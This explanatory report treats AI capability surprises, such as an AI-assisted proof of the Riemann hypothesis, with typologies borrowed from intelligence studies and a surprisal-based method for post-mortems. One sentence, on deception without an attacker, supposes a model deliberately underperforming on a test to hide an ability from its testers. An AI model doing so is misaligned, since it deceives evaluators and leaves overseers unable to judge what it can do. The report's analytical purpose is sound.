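# What Kind of Surprise Emergent AI Capabilities Are

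## What surprise and emergent capability mean

An AI capability surprise occurs when an AI system turns out to be able to do something that informed people did not expect of it, or not yet. One occurred on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

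The event may have surprised people for different reasons. Some may have thought that no AI would ever do such a thing. Others expected it, but years later. Someone else might have expected a proof this decade, but one that mathematicians could read, or one from a different company. These mistakes have different causes, so anyone who wants to know why "we" missed the event has to identify who made which mistake.

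### Whose surprise, and about what

A surprise is a mismatch between what a named person or group expected and what happened, so it requires a prior expectation. Scholars who study why governments misjudge threats define an intelligence failure in nearly the same way. Arnold's *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* defines it as a mismatch between intelligence estimates and what later information reveals.

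The Riemann proof surprised some people much more than others. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, put the proof in about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He adds that many forecasters there do not keep their numbers up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the evening before asked him whether the proof was still several years off. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, since AI had already proved a weaker version. A commenter under his post had been predicting the result for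 some time and had a bet on it, and Aaronson's nine-year-old son was not surprised at all.

Someone can be unsurprised without having forecast well: neither the commenter nor the boy was surprised, but only the commenter had an expectation that events could have proved wrong.

One event can also surprise two people about different things. *Emergence* (2025) notes that ChatGPT had abilities that some people had thought a decade away "or even not possible". People who expected these abilities in a decade were wrong about the date, while those who thought them impossible were wrong about what this kind of machine could do. The second mistake is worse and probably harder to fix.

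The standard list of what the victim of a surprise attack can be wrong about comes from Richard Betts, an American political scientist, in his 1982 book *Surprise Attack*. In the definition that Arnold quotes, the victim "does not appreciate whether, when, where, or how" an enemy will attack. The word "appreciate" fits Betts's thesis. According to Brookings' page for the book, he argues that attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them.

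In *Reseñas bibliográficas*, a review of Betts's book, Meneses Ciuffardi gives one example each of surprise about how, when and where an attack would come. France in 1940 did not know how the Germans would attack, the Soviet Union in 1941 did not know when, and the Americans at Hawaii that year did not know where. All three knew that an attack might come. Arnold finds much the same in later upheavals. Somebody had usually foreseen the broad outline, but specific warning of when and how was missing. If AI resembles war in this respect, real surprises about whether something could happen will be rarer than the headlines suggest.

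Betts wrote about armies, and other scholars extended the subject to revolutions and new weapons. The idea of sorting AI surprises the same way comes mostly from that work and is not an established method in AI research. AI surprises may not resemble those of war, and the approach needs some changes.

One change is to add "by whom". A government that fears an attack generally knows which neighbour it fears, but many companies in several countries are building AI. People hold firm views about which of them is ahead, so they can be surprised by who develops a capability first. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shocked the United States in 1957 although nobody there thought satellites impossible. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) attributes the shock to the supposedly backward Soviet Union launching one first.

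"Where" also has to change, because an AI ability has no location. The nearest equivalent is the task on which the ability shows. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, a model OpenAI introduced in 2020, could add three-digit numbers, but that even its largest version did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Someone who knew in advance exactly how big GPT-3 would be could still have been wrong about either task. So one first specifies the task, and then asks about it whether, when, how and by whom.

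Some lists also include "why". War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, gives the example of China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, when the Americans could see that China was able to attack but misjudged its reasons. "Why" does not apply to an ability that appears in a trained model, because there is no motive behind it. Some typologies do not include an attacker at all.

### How language models improve

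A language model is a program that predicts text. During training, it predicts each next piece of an enormous amount of writing and adjusts its parameters, the numerical settings inside it, to predict slightly better. The term now also covers models that handle images, computer code and commands to other software, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* explains (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

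The training loss is the model's average error at this guessing. Scale is the size of the training effort, which developers measure in computation, parameters or data. Loss falls with scale so regularly that researchers can fit a curve to it and call the curve a scaling law. A simple version is

L = c + a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the computation that goes into training, and a, b and c are numbers that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. With b at 0.05, to pick a value for illustration, ten times the computation removes about 11% of whatever loss more computation can remove. Wei and colleagues note that such curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude, a ten-million-fold range.

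That is a very high degree of predictability, but it applies to average error over all kinds of text, and most people usually want to know about specific abilities, such as whether the model can pass a law exam. They test these with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One widely used benchmark is MMLU, which has 57 tests in subjects from mathematics to law. On average over all the topics, the models that Wei and colleagues compared did no better than guessing when trained with about 10^22 arithmetic operations or fewer, but scored far above chance with 3 to 5 × 10^23. Even a forecaster with a perfect scaling law for loss could not have used it to predict where in that range the change would come.

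A benchmark score also depends on elicitation, which means drawing out an ability that a trained model already has through better prompting, tools, more thinking time or light further training. The simplest technique is to put a few worked examples before the question. Another is to have the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. A more elaborate technique uses what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, the code around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and keeps it going through a long task without a person steering. People are often surprised by what the whole arrangement produces. Alpöge's proof, for example, came from Claude and an expert number theorist who, by his own account, set the direction before Claude outpaced him near the end.

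### Three things that "emergent" can mean

AI researchers most often call unexpected abilities "emergent". Wei and colleagues took the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and defined an emergent ability of language models as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They argue that researchers therefore could not have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

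Wei and colleagues' paper collects dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's score stayed near zero as training computation grew through several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, in a version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters. So the threshold does not depend on the task alone, and the paper notes that better data or training can move it.

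The word-meaning test shows how reasoning from a flat line can go wrong. When their largest model still failed the test, GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture or training objective, and wrote that they expected a different design to help. That expectation was wrong. Google then trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of broadly the same type as GPT-3, and it scored above chance without the redesign.

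Writers use "emergent" for at least three properties, and all three occur in Wei and colleagues' paper. First, an ability can be abrupt, meaning that the score stays near chance and then climbs steeply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, treats abruptness as part of emergence, contrasting emergent abilities with gradual improvement. Second, an ability can be unpredicted. Third, it can be untrained-for, meaning that nobody explicitly included the task in the training. These properties are easy to confuse, but an ability can have one without another.

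An ability can appear abruptly and still be predictable. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, pass their input through a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Anyone who knows that minimum can tell in advance which models will fail.

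An ability can appear abruptly even when researchers deliberately train models for it. Wei and colleagues list an experiment on eight-digit addition, in which researchers gave models extra training in writing out the intermediate steps. The method helped only models with about 40 million parameters or more.

An ability that developers did not train for can still emerge gradually and be predicted. Wei and colleagues observe that larger models improve predictably on a wide range of tasks. Developers did not train for most of those tasks individually. It is harder to find a clear example of an ability that came in steps but that nobody predicted. The Riemann proof is a candidate, since AI had already proved the weaker version while the Metaculus forecast was 2035. But the example fits less well because those were steps over time, not improvements measured against model scale.

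An emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense therefore does not have to surprise anyone. They define it by comparing small and large models, and infer only that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Someone with another method, or just a different hunch, might have predicted it. Researchers also dispute how many of the jumps come from the scoring rule rather than the model.

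### Three dates for one ability

The question "When did AI become able to do this?" has up to three answers: the date a model acquires the ability, normally during training; the date someone finds it; and the date the public hears about it.

GPT-3, a model from 2020, shows how far apart the first two can be. Wei and colleagues say it can solve problems by reasoning step by step when simply told to, without worked examples, but the paper they cite for this appeared in 2022. Someone who tested GPT-3 with ordinary prompts in 2020 and found it hopeless at such problems would have reported the result accurately but been wrong to conclude that the model couldn't solve them.

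The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was published only four days after it was found, but the delay still misled people. Alpöge's own timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, dates the proof to 16 November. At Aaronson's dinner on the 19th, his companion asked how many years away a proof was, unaware that it had been found three days earlier. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the timing was subject to a constraint that Alpöge had discussed with Anthropic's leadership, so the delay was not just for tidying up. Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of success within a 40-day window. He thinks the forecast's biggest error was failing to treat the question itself as evidence that the proof might already exist.

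The order of the dates matters as well as the gaps between them. Arnold's example is the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, which American intelligence discovered before they were operational. He argues that the surprise would have been greater if the missiles had been ready for use before they were discovered, and much greater if the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had unveiled them in public first. With an AI model, discovery cannot come first, because nobody can find an ability that the model does not have yet. The closest equivalent would be to notice signs of the ability in earlier, smaller models.

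A post-mortem is a structured inquiry, after a surprise, into who expected what and what they could have known. Investigators of an AI surprise should first choose a typology that doesn't require an attacker, then use records from the time to reconstruct what people expected and what evidence they had. Next, they should check whether the jump is in the model or in the measurement, and whether smaller models showed signs of it. It then makes sense to classify the surprise as one about whether, when, how or who, and finally to ask whether a competent observer could have avoided it with reasonable effort.

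## Sorting surprises when there is no attacker

The choice of typology comes first in a post-mortem because it determines what evidence the investigators look for. They need dated forecasts to check whether people got a date wrong, but to check whether people misunderstood the technology, they need the arguments behind the forecasts, which are harder to find. Military and intelligence organisations have produced several typologies, mostly with an enemy in mind, and scholars have added others.

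### How deep the mistake goes

In 1983 the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir distinguished situational from fundamental surprise while trying to explain why Egypt and Syria had caught Israel unprepared in the 1973 Yom Kippur War. A situational surprise contradicts a particular expectation, while a fundamental surprise contradicts the beliefs behind such expectations. Shapira (2025), in *Early Warning Revisited*, a study of Israeli military intelligence, reports that Lanir considered the war a fundamental surprise. The Israelis had misjudged when and where an attack would come, but Lanir thought the greater shock was learning that they had been wrong about the strength of their own army and society.

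Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, list four differences that Lanir saw between situational and fundamental surprise. A fundamental surprise refutes basic beliefs about how things work, while a situational one is compatible with them. People can say in advance what to watch for to avoid a situational surprise, but not a fundamental one. Learning from a situational surprise seems easy, while learning from a fundamental one is hard. Finally, advance information prevents a situational surprise but causes a fundamental one. An officer who learns the hour of an attack can mobilise in time. Someone who is sure that no machine can do original mathematics, and who hears that one will do so next month, is shocked a month early or, more likely, doesn't believe it.

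Wears and Webb studied an event that involved both kinds of surprise. Late one Monday evening, a network component failed at a large urban teaching hospital, and nearly all its computer systems went down for 67 hours. The hospital had been through a total failure 13 years before, so this looked like a familiar kind of accident. But when technicians replaced the part, the systems still would not start. An abandoned project had left behind software that nobody knew about and had changed the permissions on the start-up files, so the technicians could not correct them. Only the IT department learned the more disturbing lesson, that it had been wrong to think it understood its own system. Most of the hospital still thought of the outage as a hardware failure, and the hospital's review produced 104 lessons, all of them local and technical.

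Wears and Webb consider this a classic error, in which people reinterpret a fundamental surprise as a situational one. Woods, Dekker and colleagues describe the same tendency to settle for local causes. In one of their examples, people had noticed a fire overseas but thought it irrelevant until they had a fire of their own. After an AI surprise, the convenient local explanation might be that a company spent more on training than anybody realised. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why so many people thought more training would not produce the ability.

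Experts disagree about which label fits even the most famous case, the 1973 war. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, calls it a situational surprise because Israeli intelligence was already concentrating on the two armies that attacked. He reserves "fundamental" for things that nobody had considered possible. Lanir and Bar agree on the facts, but Lanir's test is what the Israelis learned about themselves, while Bar's is whether they had already identified the enemy as a threat. An investigator who uses these labels should therefore say which belief failed and who held it.

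One of Bar's examples of a fundamental surprise is the atomic bomb, as Japan's leaders experienced it in 1945. They knew about the technology but thought a bomb infeasible, and did not expect the Americans to build and use one. This is probably the closest historical parallel to an AI expert who knows exactly how language models work and is therefore confident that they will never do some particular thing.

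Lanir's two categories do not tell an investigator what was wrong with somebody's reasoning. Philosophical work on intelligence offers five finer ones:

- People have no expectation at all, like a child who has never seen anyone toss a coin.
- They know the alternatives but have too little evidence to choose between them.
- They hold a belief that is well justified but false.
- Their theory is too incomplete to support a belief.
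- They rely on a way of thinking that usually works, and this time it gives them a completely false expectation.

The fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 shows how hard it can be to choose among these. By Bar's account, Western and Israeli intelligence services trusted the Shah's secret police, SAVAK, to know how much opposition he faced, because secret police watch domestic opinion so closely. That looks like a justified belief that turned out to be false. But Bar thinks the trust was ill-advised, because a secret police force will never admit to foreigners that it has failed at its main task. If he is right, the services relied on SAVAK out of bad habit, and their belief was not justified.

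GPT-3's developers blamed the model's design for its failure on the word-meaning test. Their case is easier to classify because they had too little evidence to choose between two explanations.

### Where the new capability comes from

Defence planners care less about the victim's reasoning than about what the other side might use. The US Defense Intelligence Agency lists four types of technology surprise. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) restates them for the US Army and gives a historical example of each.

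The first type is a major breakthrough in science or engineering, which the National Academies committee considers rare. The committee's example is stealth. A secret American programme of the 1970s led to the F-117, an aircraft that could avoid detection by radar. Another type is the revelation of a secret advance. The technology may not be new, but nobody expected the other side to have it. The British broke Germany's Enigma cipher with the help of the Bombe, a machine whose existence they did not admit until the mid-1970s. A surprise can also come from faster progress than expected. Germany and Britain both had radar in 1940, but the British system had greater range and accuracy. Finally, someone can find a new use for existing resources. The Germans invaded France in 1940 without the heavy tanks for which they later became known. They won by grouping their tanks into divisions, supporting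 them with mechanised infantry and aircraft, and concentrating them against weak points.

The examples fit the types less neatly than they appear to in the list. Stealth aircraft drew on pioneering work by a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, but the Americans developed them in secret, so they could equally be an example of a secret advance. The committee shows that Britain was ahead in radar, but not what the Germans had expected, so it is unclear whether they were surprised. The Germans were wrong about Enigma for years without finding out, so they had no moment of surprise during the war.

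The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, drew up a similar list for a 2008 study of "capability surprise". Its sources of surprise are scientific breakthrough, rapid fielding and operational innovation, which match all of the Defense Intelligence Agency's types except the secret advance. The board also listed "known surprises", the few that the country should be anticipating. This kind of surprise is common. People can agree that an AI ability is coming, make no preparations, and then feel surprised when it arrives.

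At the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Langan Riekhof and Lin sort surprises by when they occur in a technology's life. They say that technology can cause strategic surprise without anyone intending it, which makes their scheme easier to apply to AI. In the early stages, a revolutionary discovery can emerge. In 1982, for example, researchers reported prions, infectious agents that seemed to lack DNA and RNA. An innovation can also arrive at an unexpected time, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had estimated. Or people can find an unintended use for an existing technology, as soldiers in Ukraine did when they dropped grenades from drones built for hobby photography.

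Langan Riekhof and Lin add that even good scientists can find it hard to tell a new breakthrough from an error, a point missing from the military lists. Prions were real, but cold fusion, which would have been at least as revolutionary, was an error. So it may have been reasonable to doubt a real AI breakthrough on the day it was announced, depending on how often similar announcements had been wrong and how quickly the doubter could have checked.

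### Slow change that ends in a shock

The remaining Hoover categories concern what happens after a capability exists. A technology can spread unexpectedly fast or far. Facebook, for example, began as a way for college students to communicate and became a source of news in many countries within a decade. A technology can also have unforeseen secondary effects, such as the cancers caused by asbestos, or combine with other technologies, as the internet did with personal computers and smartphones. These surprises may matter more to most people than surprises about capabilities, but they need a separate inquiry because someone can predict a capability perfectly and still be surprised by its effects.

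The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, gives more attention to slow change than the military lists do. It is based on one senior analyst's review of more than two dozen surprises that American, British, French, Israeli and Soviet services suffered between 1939 and 2010. The analyst sorted them into three types.

Sudden hostile action is a deliberate act by a unified actor against an unprepared opponent, such as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. System shock is the abrupt failure or transformation of a complex system, such as the Shah's regime in Iran. It results from many people's actions, but none of them designs the outcome. Tectonic transformation takes years or decades and changes a whole domain, as the World Wide Web did. Such changes are "hidden in plain sight", less noticeable than the daily crises in the news. They often end in what the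 CIA calls an epiphany, an event that shows how large the change has been. The CIA's example is the atomic bomb.

In a tectonic transformation, the driver of the change is usually common knowledge, and the surprise lies in the consequences. The CIA's analyst had other things in mind, but this describes the recent history of language models rather well. The scaling laws were public for years, but few people outside the field paid attention, and many of them realized what was happening only when they saw ChatGPT. If so, a shock on a particular day doesn't prove that the technology jumped that day, since people may simply have started paying attention then.

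The CIA's other two types are less useful for sorting AI cases. The aid treats military technology as a form of hostile action, so it puts the 1949 Soviet bomb in the same category as Pearl Harbor, while Langan Riekhof and Lin use the same bomb as an example of surprise about timing. The aid also acknowledges that its types overlap. In its account of the Cuban missile crisis, the development of nuclear missiles was a tectonic transformation, the collapse of the Batista dictatorship was a system shock, and the secret Soviet deployment was a hostile action. This overlap is a good reason to classify the parts of an event separately instead of arguing over a single label.

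### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Much of the advice in this literature is about understanding how an adversary thinks. The CIA's list of barriers to anticipating hostile action includes deception, underestimating an opponent's commitment, and mirror-imaging, or assuming that the opponent thinks as you do. None of this helps to predict what a language model will be able to do after training, because no opponent is choosing the result. Shapira mentions Klaus Knorr's 1964 distinction between technical surprise and behavioural surprise, in which an adversary acts out of character. An unexpected ability in a model is a technical surprise. The old advice still applies to behavioural surprises, such as a company's decision to spend ten times as much on training or to release a model early.

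Without an attacker, deception is also mostly absent. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that Russia disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as exercises. Nothing in a model's ordinary training resembles this. A possible exception is a model that deliberately does badly on a test and so hides an ability from its testers.

Secrecy is still a source of surprise when there is no attacker, and it can mislead people even if no one plans to deceive them. Companies have commercial and safety reasons for not publishing what their unreleased models can do. The delay in releasing the Riemann proof misled people in this way.

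Fixed assumptions also carry over to AI. During the Second World War, the British dropped strips of metal, known as chaff, to confuse German radar. The Germans had tested a similar weapon, but according to the National Academies they ended the programme because they feared that the British might learn of it. They understood how chaff worked, but wrongly assumed that nobody else would develop it if they kept quiet. Michael Handel, a professor at the US Naval War College, concluded that it is more prudent to "assume that the enemy knows as much as oneself". An AI company that finds a dangerous ability and says nothing should probably make the same assumption about its competitors.

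People can hold on to an assumption despite a lot of contrary evidence. In August 1942, eight months after Pearl Harbor, the Japanese navy routed Allied warships off Savo Island, in the Pacific. Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, who commanded the American amphibious forces, wrote afterwards that most of his officers and men had despised the Japanese and felt sure of victory, in spite of "ample evidence of enemy capabilities". Turner thought this attitude mattered more than the surprise.

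The CIA warns most often about analysts' assumption that tomorrow will look like today. The habit is hard to break because on most days they are right. People can easily reason the same way about a benchmark score that has stayed near zero through several generations of models. The aid's remedy is to think about sudden changes in other fields, such as phase transitions in physics, like water freezing. That can help people imagine a jump, but it isn't evidence that a particular ability will make one.

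### Which typology to use

The table matches the typologies to the questions of whether, when, how and who. The mapping is original to this report, and some placements are debatable.

| Typology | Whether | When | How | Who | Outside the four questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanir's two kinds | Usually fundamental | Usually situational | Usually situational | Usually situational | |
| Defense Intelligence Agency's four types | Breakthrough | Faster progress than expected | New application | Revealed secret advance | |
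| Hostile action, shock and transformation | | Hostile action; system shock | Hostile action by new methods | | Tectonic transformation, where the surprise is in the consequences |
| Five flaws in knowledge | No expectation; incomplete theory | Too little evidence to choose | Too little evidence to choose | Too little evidence to choose | Justified false belief and misleading habit, which fit any of the four |
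| Stages of a technology's life | Emergence | Timing | Novel application | | Diffusion; secondary implications; cascading effects |

Lanir's row includes the word "usually" because his distinction does not correspond exactly to the others. Suppose someone expected an ability in 2040 and it came in 2026. If it came early because of one unusually large training run, the surprise is situational. If the person's whole understanding of how AI improves was wrong, the surprise is fundamental, even though the mistake in both cases was about the date.

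The best questions to start with in a post-mortem of a capability surprise are whether, when, how and who, because investigators can compare the answers with what people wrote down beforehand. The Defense Intelligence Agency's types of surprise come closest to these questions, but its "revealed secret advance" combines who had the capability with the fact that they hid it. Investigators may want to separate the two, since better forecasting might have helped with the first but perhaps not with the second.

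Lanir's distinction is most useful later, when an organisation has to decide how much of its thinking to revise. The five flaws in knowledge are for examining one forecaster's reasoning in detail, which requires good records of that reasoning. The Hoover stages or the CIA's tectonic transformation are better for studying how a released model changes schools or labour markets. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) offers a typology of warning success and failure designed to assess how well the people responsible for warning did their job.

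### Measuring the parts of a surprise

A single event often surprises people about several things at once, and they then argue about which mattered most. If a forecaster gave probabilities beforehand, simple arithmetic can help. The method is new to this report and uses only ordinary probability theory, but it is not a standard tool in intelligence studies or AI research.

Start with the probability that the forecaster gave to everything that happened: that the ability would appear at all, by this date, by this route and from this developer. The chain rule of probability splits it into four factors, where the vertical bar means "given that":

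P(what happened) = P(ever) × P(by this date | ever) × P(this route | ever, by this date) × P(this actor | ever, by this date, by this route)

In practice "ever" needs an end date, such as 2100, or nobody could settle it.

The surprisal of an event, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave it. An event with a probability of one half, such as a fair coin landing heads, has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds a bit. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the total surprisal is the sum of four parts, one for each question.

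In an invented example, a forecaster starts the year thinking it 90% likely that AI will someday be able to do a certain task. Assuming it will, she gives a 2% chance that this happens by the end of the year. If it does happen that soon, she gives a 25% chance to one particular technical route and, given that route, a 50% chance to one particular company. All of it then happens. The four probabilities multiply to 0.00225, or about 1 in 444. Their surprisals are about 0.15, 5.6, 2 and 1 bits, which add up to about 8.8. Timing accounts for nearly two thirds of the total. If she later says she never thought AI could do the task, she is misremembering, because she had thought it 90% likely that AI someday would.

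The date factor only measures how early an ability arrives. If the ability arrives much later than the forecaster expected, she will have given a high probability to its arriving by then, so the formula will show almost no surprise. For late arrivals, the formula should instead use the probability that the ability would take at least that long.

We can't split a single overall probability in this way. Claude gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days, so success would be about 11 bits of surprise. But we can't tell from that forecast how much of the doubt was about the date and how much was about whether AI could do it at all.

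The split also depends on the order of the questions. This example uses new invented numbers and covers only the date and the company. A forecaster gives a 2% chance that the ability will come this year, and if it does, a 50% chance that it will come from company A. She thinks A moves fast but will probably be beaten if the ability takes longer to arrive, so her overall probability that A gets there first is only 10%. The ability comes this year, from A. She had given that combination a probability of 1%, so her total surprise is 6.6 bits.

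If she asks about the date first, the date accounts for 5.6 bits of the surprise and the company for 1. If she asks about the company first, the company accounts for 3.3 bits. The date then also accounts for 3.3, because her probability of an arrival this year, given that A wins, was 1% divided by 10%, or one in ten. The total is 6.6 bits either way, but the date's share falls from most of it to half.

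The question of whether the ability appears has to come first, since the other questions make no sense if it never does, but the rest can go in any order. Investigators should fix the order before they look at the numbers, or they may pick the one that supports the conclusion they want. They could also average over the possible orders, which here would assign about 4.5 bits to the date and 2.2 to the company.

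Another problem is that asking for a more specific answer can add bits without making the outcome more surprising. Suppose 20 laboratories are equally likely to be the first to develop a capability. Whichever one succeeds, the surprisal is 4.3 bits, although no sensible person would be astonished. The abstract of the philosophy paper *What Makes Something Surprising?* uses its own length as an example. Readers had no reason to expect exactly 190 words, but the number does not surprise them.

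The remedy is to compare each figure with the surprisal the forecaster should have expected, which is the average surprisal of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. With 20 equally likely laboratories, the expected and actual surprisal are both 4.3 bits, so the excess is zero. The next table makes the same comparison for the first example, assuming the forecaster saw four equally likely routes and two equally likely companies.

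| Question | Probability given | Surprisal (bits) | Expected surprisal (bits) | Excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 | −0.32 |
| When | 0.02 | 5.64 | 0.14 | 5.50 |
| How | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Who | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Only the date was a real surprise. The 3 bits for route and company disappear because the forecaster already knew she was uncertain about both. The figure for "whether" is negative because events went the way she thought likely.

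The surprisal formula doesn't work for the people who were most surprised. If someone gave an ability a probability of zero, the surprisal is infinite, and if they never thought of the ability, there is no probability to put into the formula. Many of Lanir's fundamental surprises are like this. An investigator has to go back to what these people said and wrote to work out which belief led them to rule out or overlook the ability.

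## Reconstructing what was expected and what could have been known

Investigators who go back to what people said and wrote before an AI surprise need to work out both how surprised those people were and whether they should have been. These questions need separate answers, because someone who was badly surprised can look as if they made a bad mistake even when they forecast carefully and nobody could have foreseen what happened. A careless forecaster, meanwhile, may be only mildly surprised by something obvious.

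Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, define surprise only by what people believed. They developed their framework from six crises, ranging from the Rwandan genocide of 1994 to the rise of Islamic State in 2014. Ephraim Kam had earlier counted the victim's lack of preparation as part of the surprise. Ikani and colleagues leave it out because a government can be completely surprised and still cope well if its soldiers and emergency services are useful in many kinds of crisis. Similarly, a company with well-maintained software might come through an unexpected advance in AI hacking without damage, but its managers would be no less surprised.

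### How surprised people were

Ikani and colleagues rate surprise on three dimensions. Dissonance is the gap between people's beliefs before and after the event. Scope is how much of the event they were wrong about, from a few details to all of it. Spread is how many of the relevant people were surprised. Each can be partial, significant or perfect. They wrote these definitions with threats to governments in mind, and the table adapts them to AI.

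| | Partial | Significant | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Thought the ability possible but unlikely | Considered the ability and thought it impossible or very unlikely | Never considered the ability |
| Scope | Expected something of the kind, but got some important details wrong | Expected something of the kind, but got all the important details wrong | Expected neither the ability nor its details |
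| Spread | Some researchers, forecasters, executives and officials | Most of them | All of them |

A surprise about whether an ability would appear is significant in dissonance if someone considered the ability and ruled it out, and perfect in dissonance if they never thought of it. Someone who ruled it out probably had an argument that an investigator can find and examine, but there is no such argument if they never thought of the ability.

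The surprise of the Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011 was only partial in scope. Most European officials knew that unrest in one North African country could spread to others, but they were surprised by how it spread, how fast and how far. Similarly, the Metaculus forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but thought it was years away.

Knowing who was surprised and who wasn't can help explain a surprise. If an AI proof astonishes number theorists but not the people who train language models, the number theorists may have needed to talk to those people more than they needed a better theory of AI. If junior staff at a company expected an ability and the executives did not, the investigators should look at how people inside the company pass on warnings.

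Ikani and colleagues say that the three dimensions add up to an overall degree of surprise, but they give no weights, so it is safer to report each one separately. If nobody recorded an expectation, they suggest looking for a sudden shift of attention and resources towards the event just after it happened, or a sudden willingness to accept new claims about it. Inaction does not show that people weren't surprised, because they can be shocked and still do nothing.

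### Recovering the expectation

The best evidence of what people expected is a number with a date on it. Investigators can recover such evidence in roughly this order.

Anyone reconstructing what was expected should name the group whose expectations they want to know before checking who turned out to be right. Otherwise they can support almost any conclusion by quoting only people who doubted the event or only people who predicted it. Ikani (2025) reports a 2014 poll, taken on the eve of Russia's intervention in Crimea, in which only 14% of 905 scholars of international relations thought annexation likely. Because the group is named, we know whose expectations the poll measured and when. But 14% is the share of scholars who thought annexation likely, not the probability they gave it. A scholar who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 1% would both have been among the other 86%.

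Next, the investigators need the question as people worded it at the time. "When will someone prove the Riemann hypothesis?" and "When will an AI prove it?" are different questions, and neither specifies that mathematicians must be able to read the proof. After the event, investigators can easily reword the question to fit what happened, and then credit or blame people for answers they never gave.

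The investigators should then look at the forecasts themselves, including those from forecasting contests that have covered AI. They should check when each forecaster last updated, since sites like Metaculus can still show old forecasts. They should also be careful about turning words into numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, according to Ikani and colleagues, decision-makers took a "fair chance" of success to mean that success was likely, when the phrase stood for odds of only about one in three. If an AI researcher wrote that something was "a long way off", a range of dates represents that view more accurately than a single year.

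If there are no forecasts, published papers can show what researchers expected. GPT-3's developers wrote that they expected a different design to do better on the word-meaning test. Their statement has a date and named authors, but no probability.

The last source is memory, which Ikani and colleagues warn can be wrong in both directions, even when nobody means to lie. Analysts may remember being less surprised than they were, because surprise suggests they did their job badly, while decision-makers may remember being more surprised, because that excuses their failure to act. After an AI surprise, we would expect some researchers to remember having seen it coming and some regulators to remember it as unforeseeable.

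Even people with no such motive find it hard to recover an earlier state of mind. Wohlstetter (1965) wrote in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* that the atmosphere of the Cuban missile crisis, three years earlier, already seemed almost as hard to recall as the weeks before Pearl Harbor.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that started research on the subject.

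Fischhoff gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words about a real but obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes, which for this war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as what had really happened, so three of those groups got false information.

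Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. Falsely reporting a Gurkha victory also raised the average probability students gave it, from 21.3% to 38.4%. The groups had only about 20 students each, but Fischhoff repeated the procedure with other students and three other events. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome made it seem more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

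He then asked new groups to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. This hardly reduced the average shift, which was still 9.2 points, although the shift almost vanished for the British victory. When he asked another set of students to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome, the shift was 8.7 points. These students were in the same position as someone running a post-mortem, who has to judge what other people could have seen.

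Knowing the outcome also changed which evidence seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who did not know the outcome rated the relevance of this fact at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.8 for those who believed the British had won and 4.1 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, an investigator who knows that an AI ability appeared will probably find the papers that hinted at it more important than they seemed when published.

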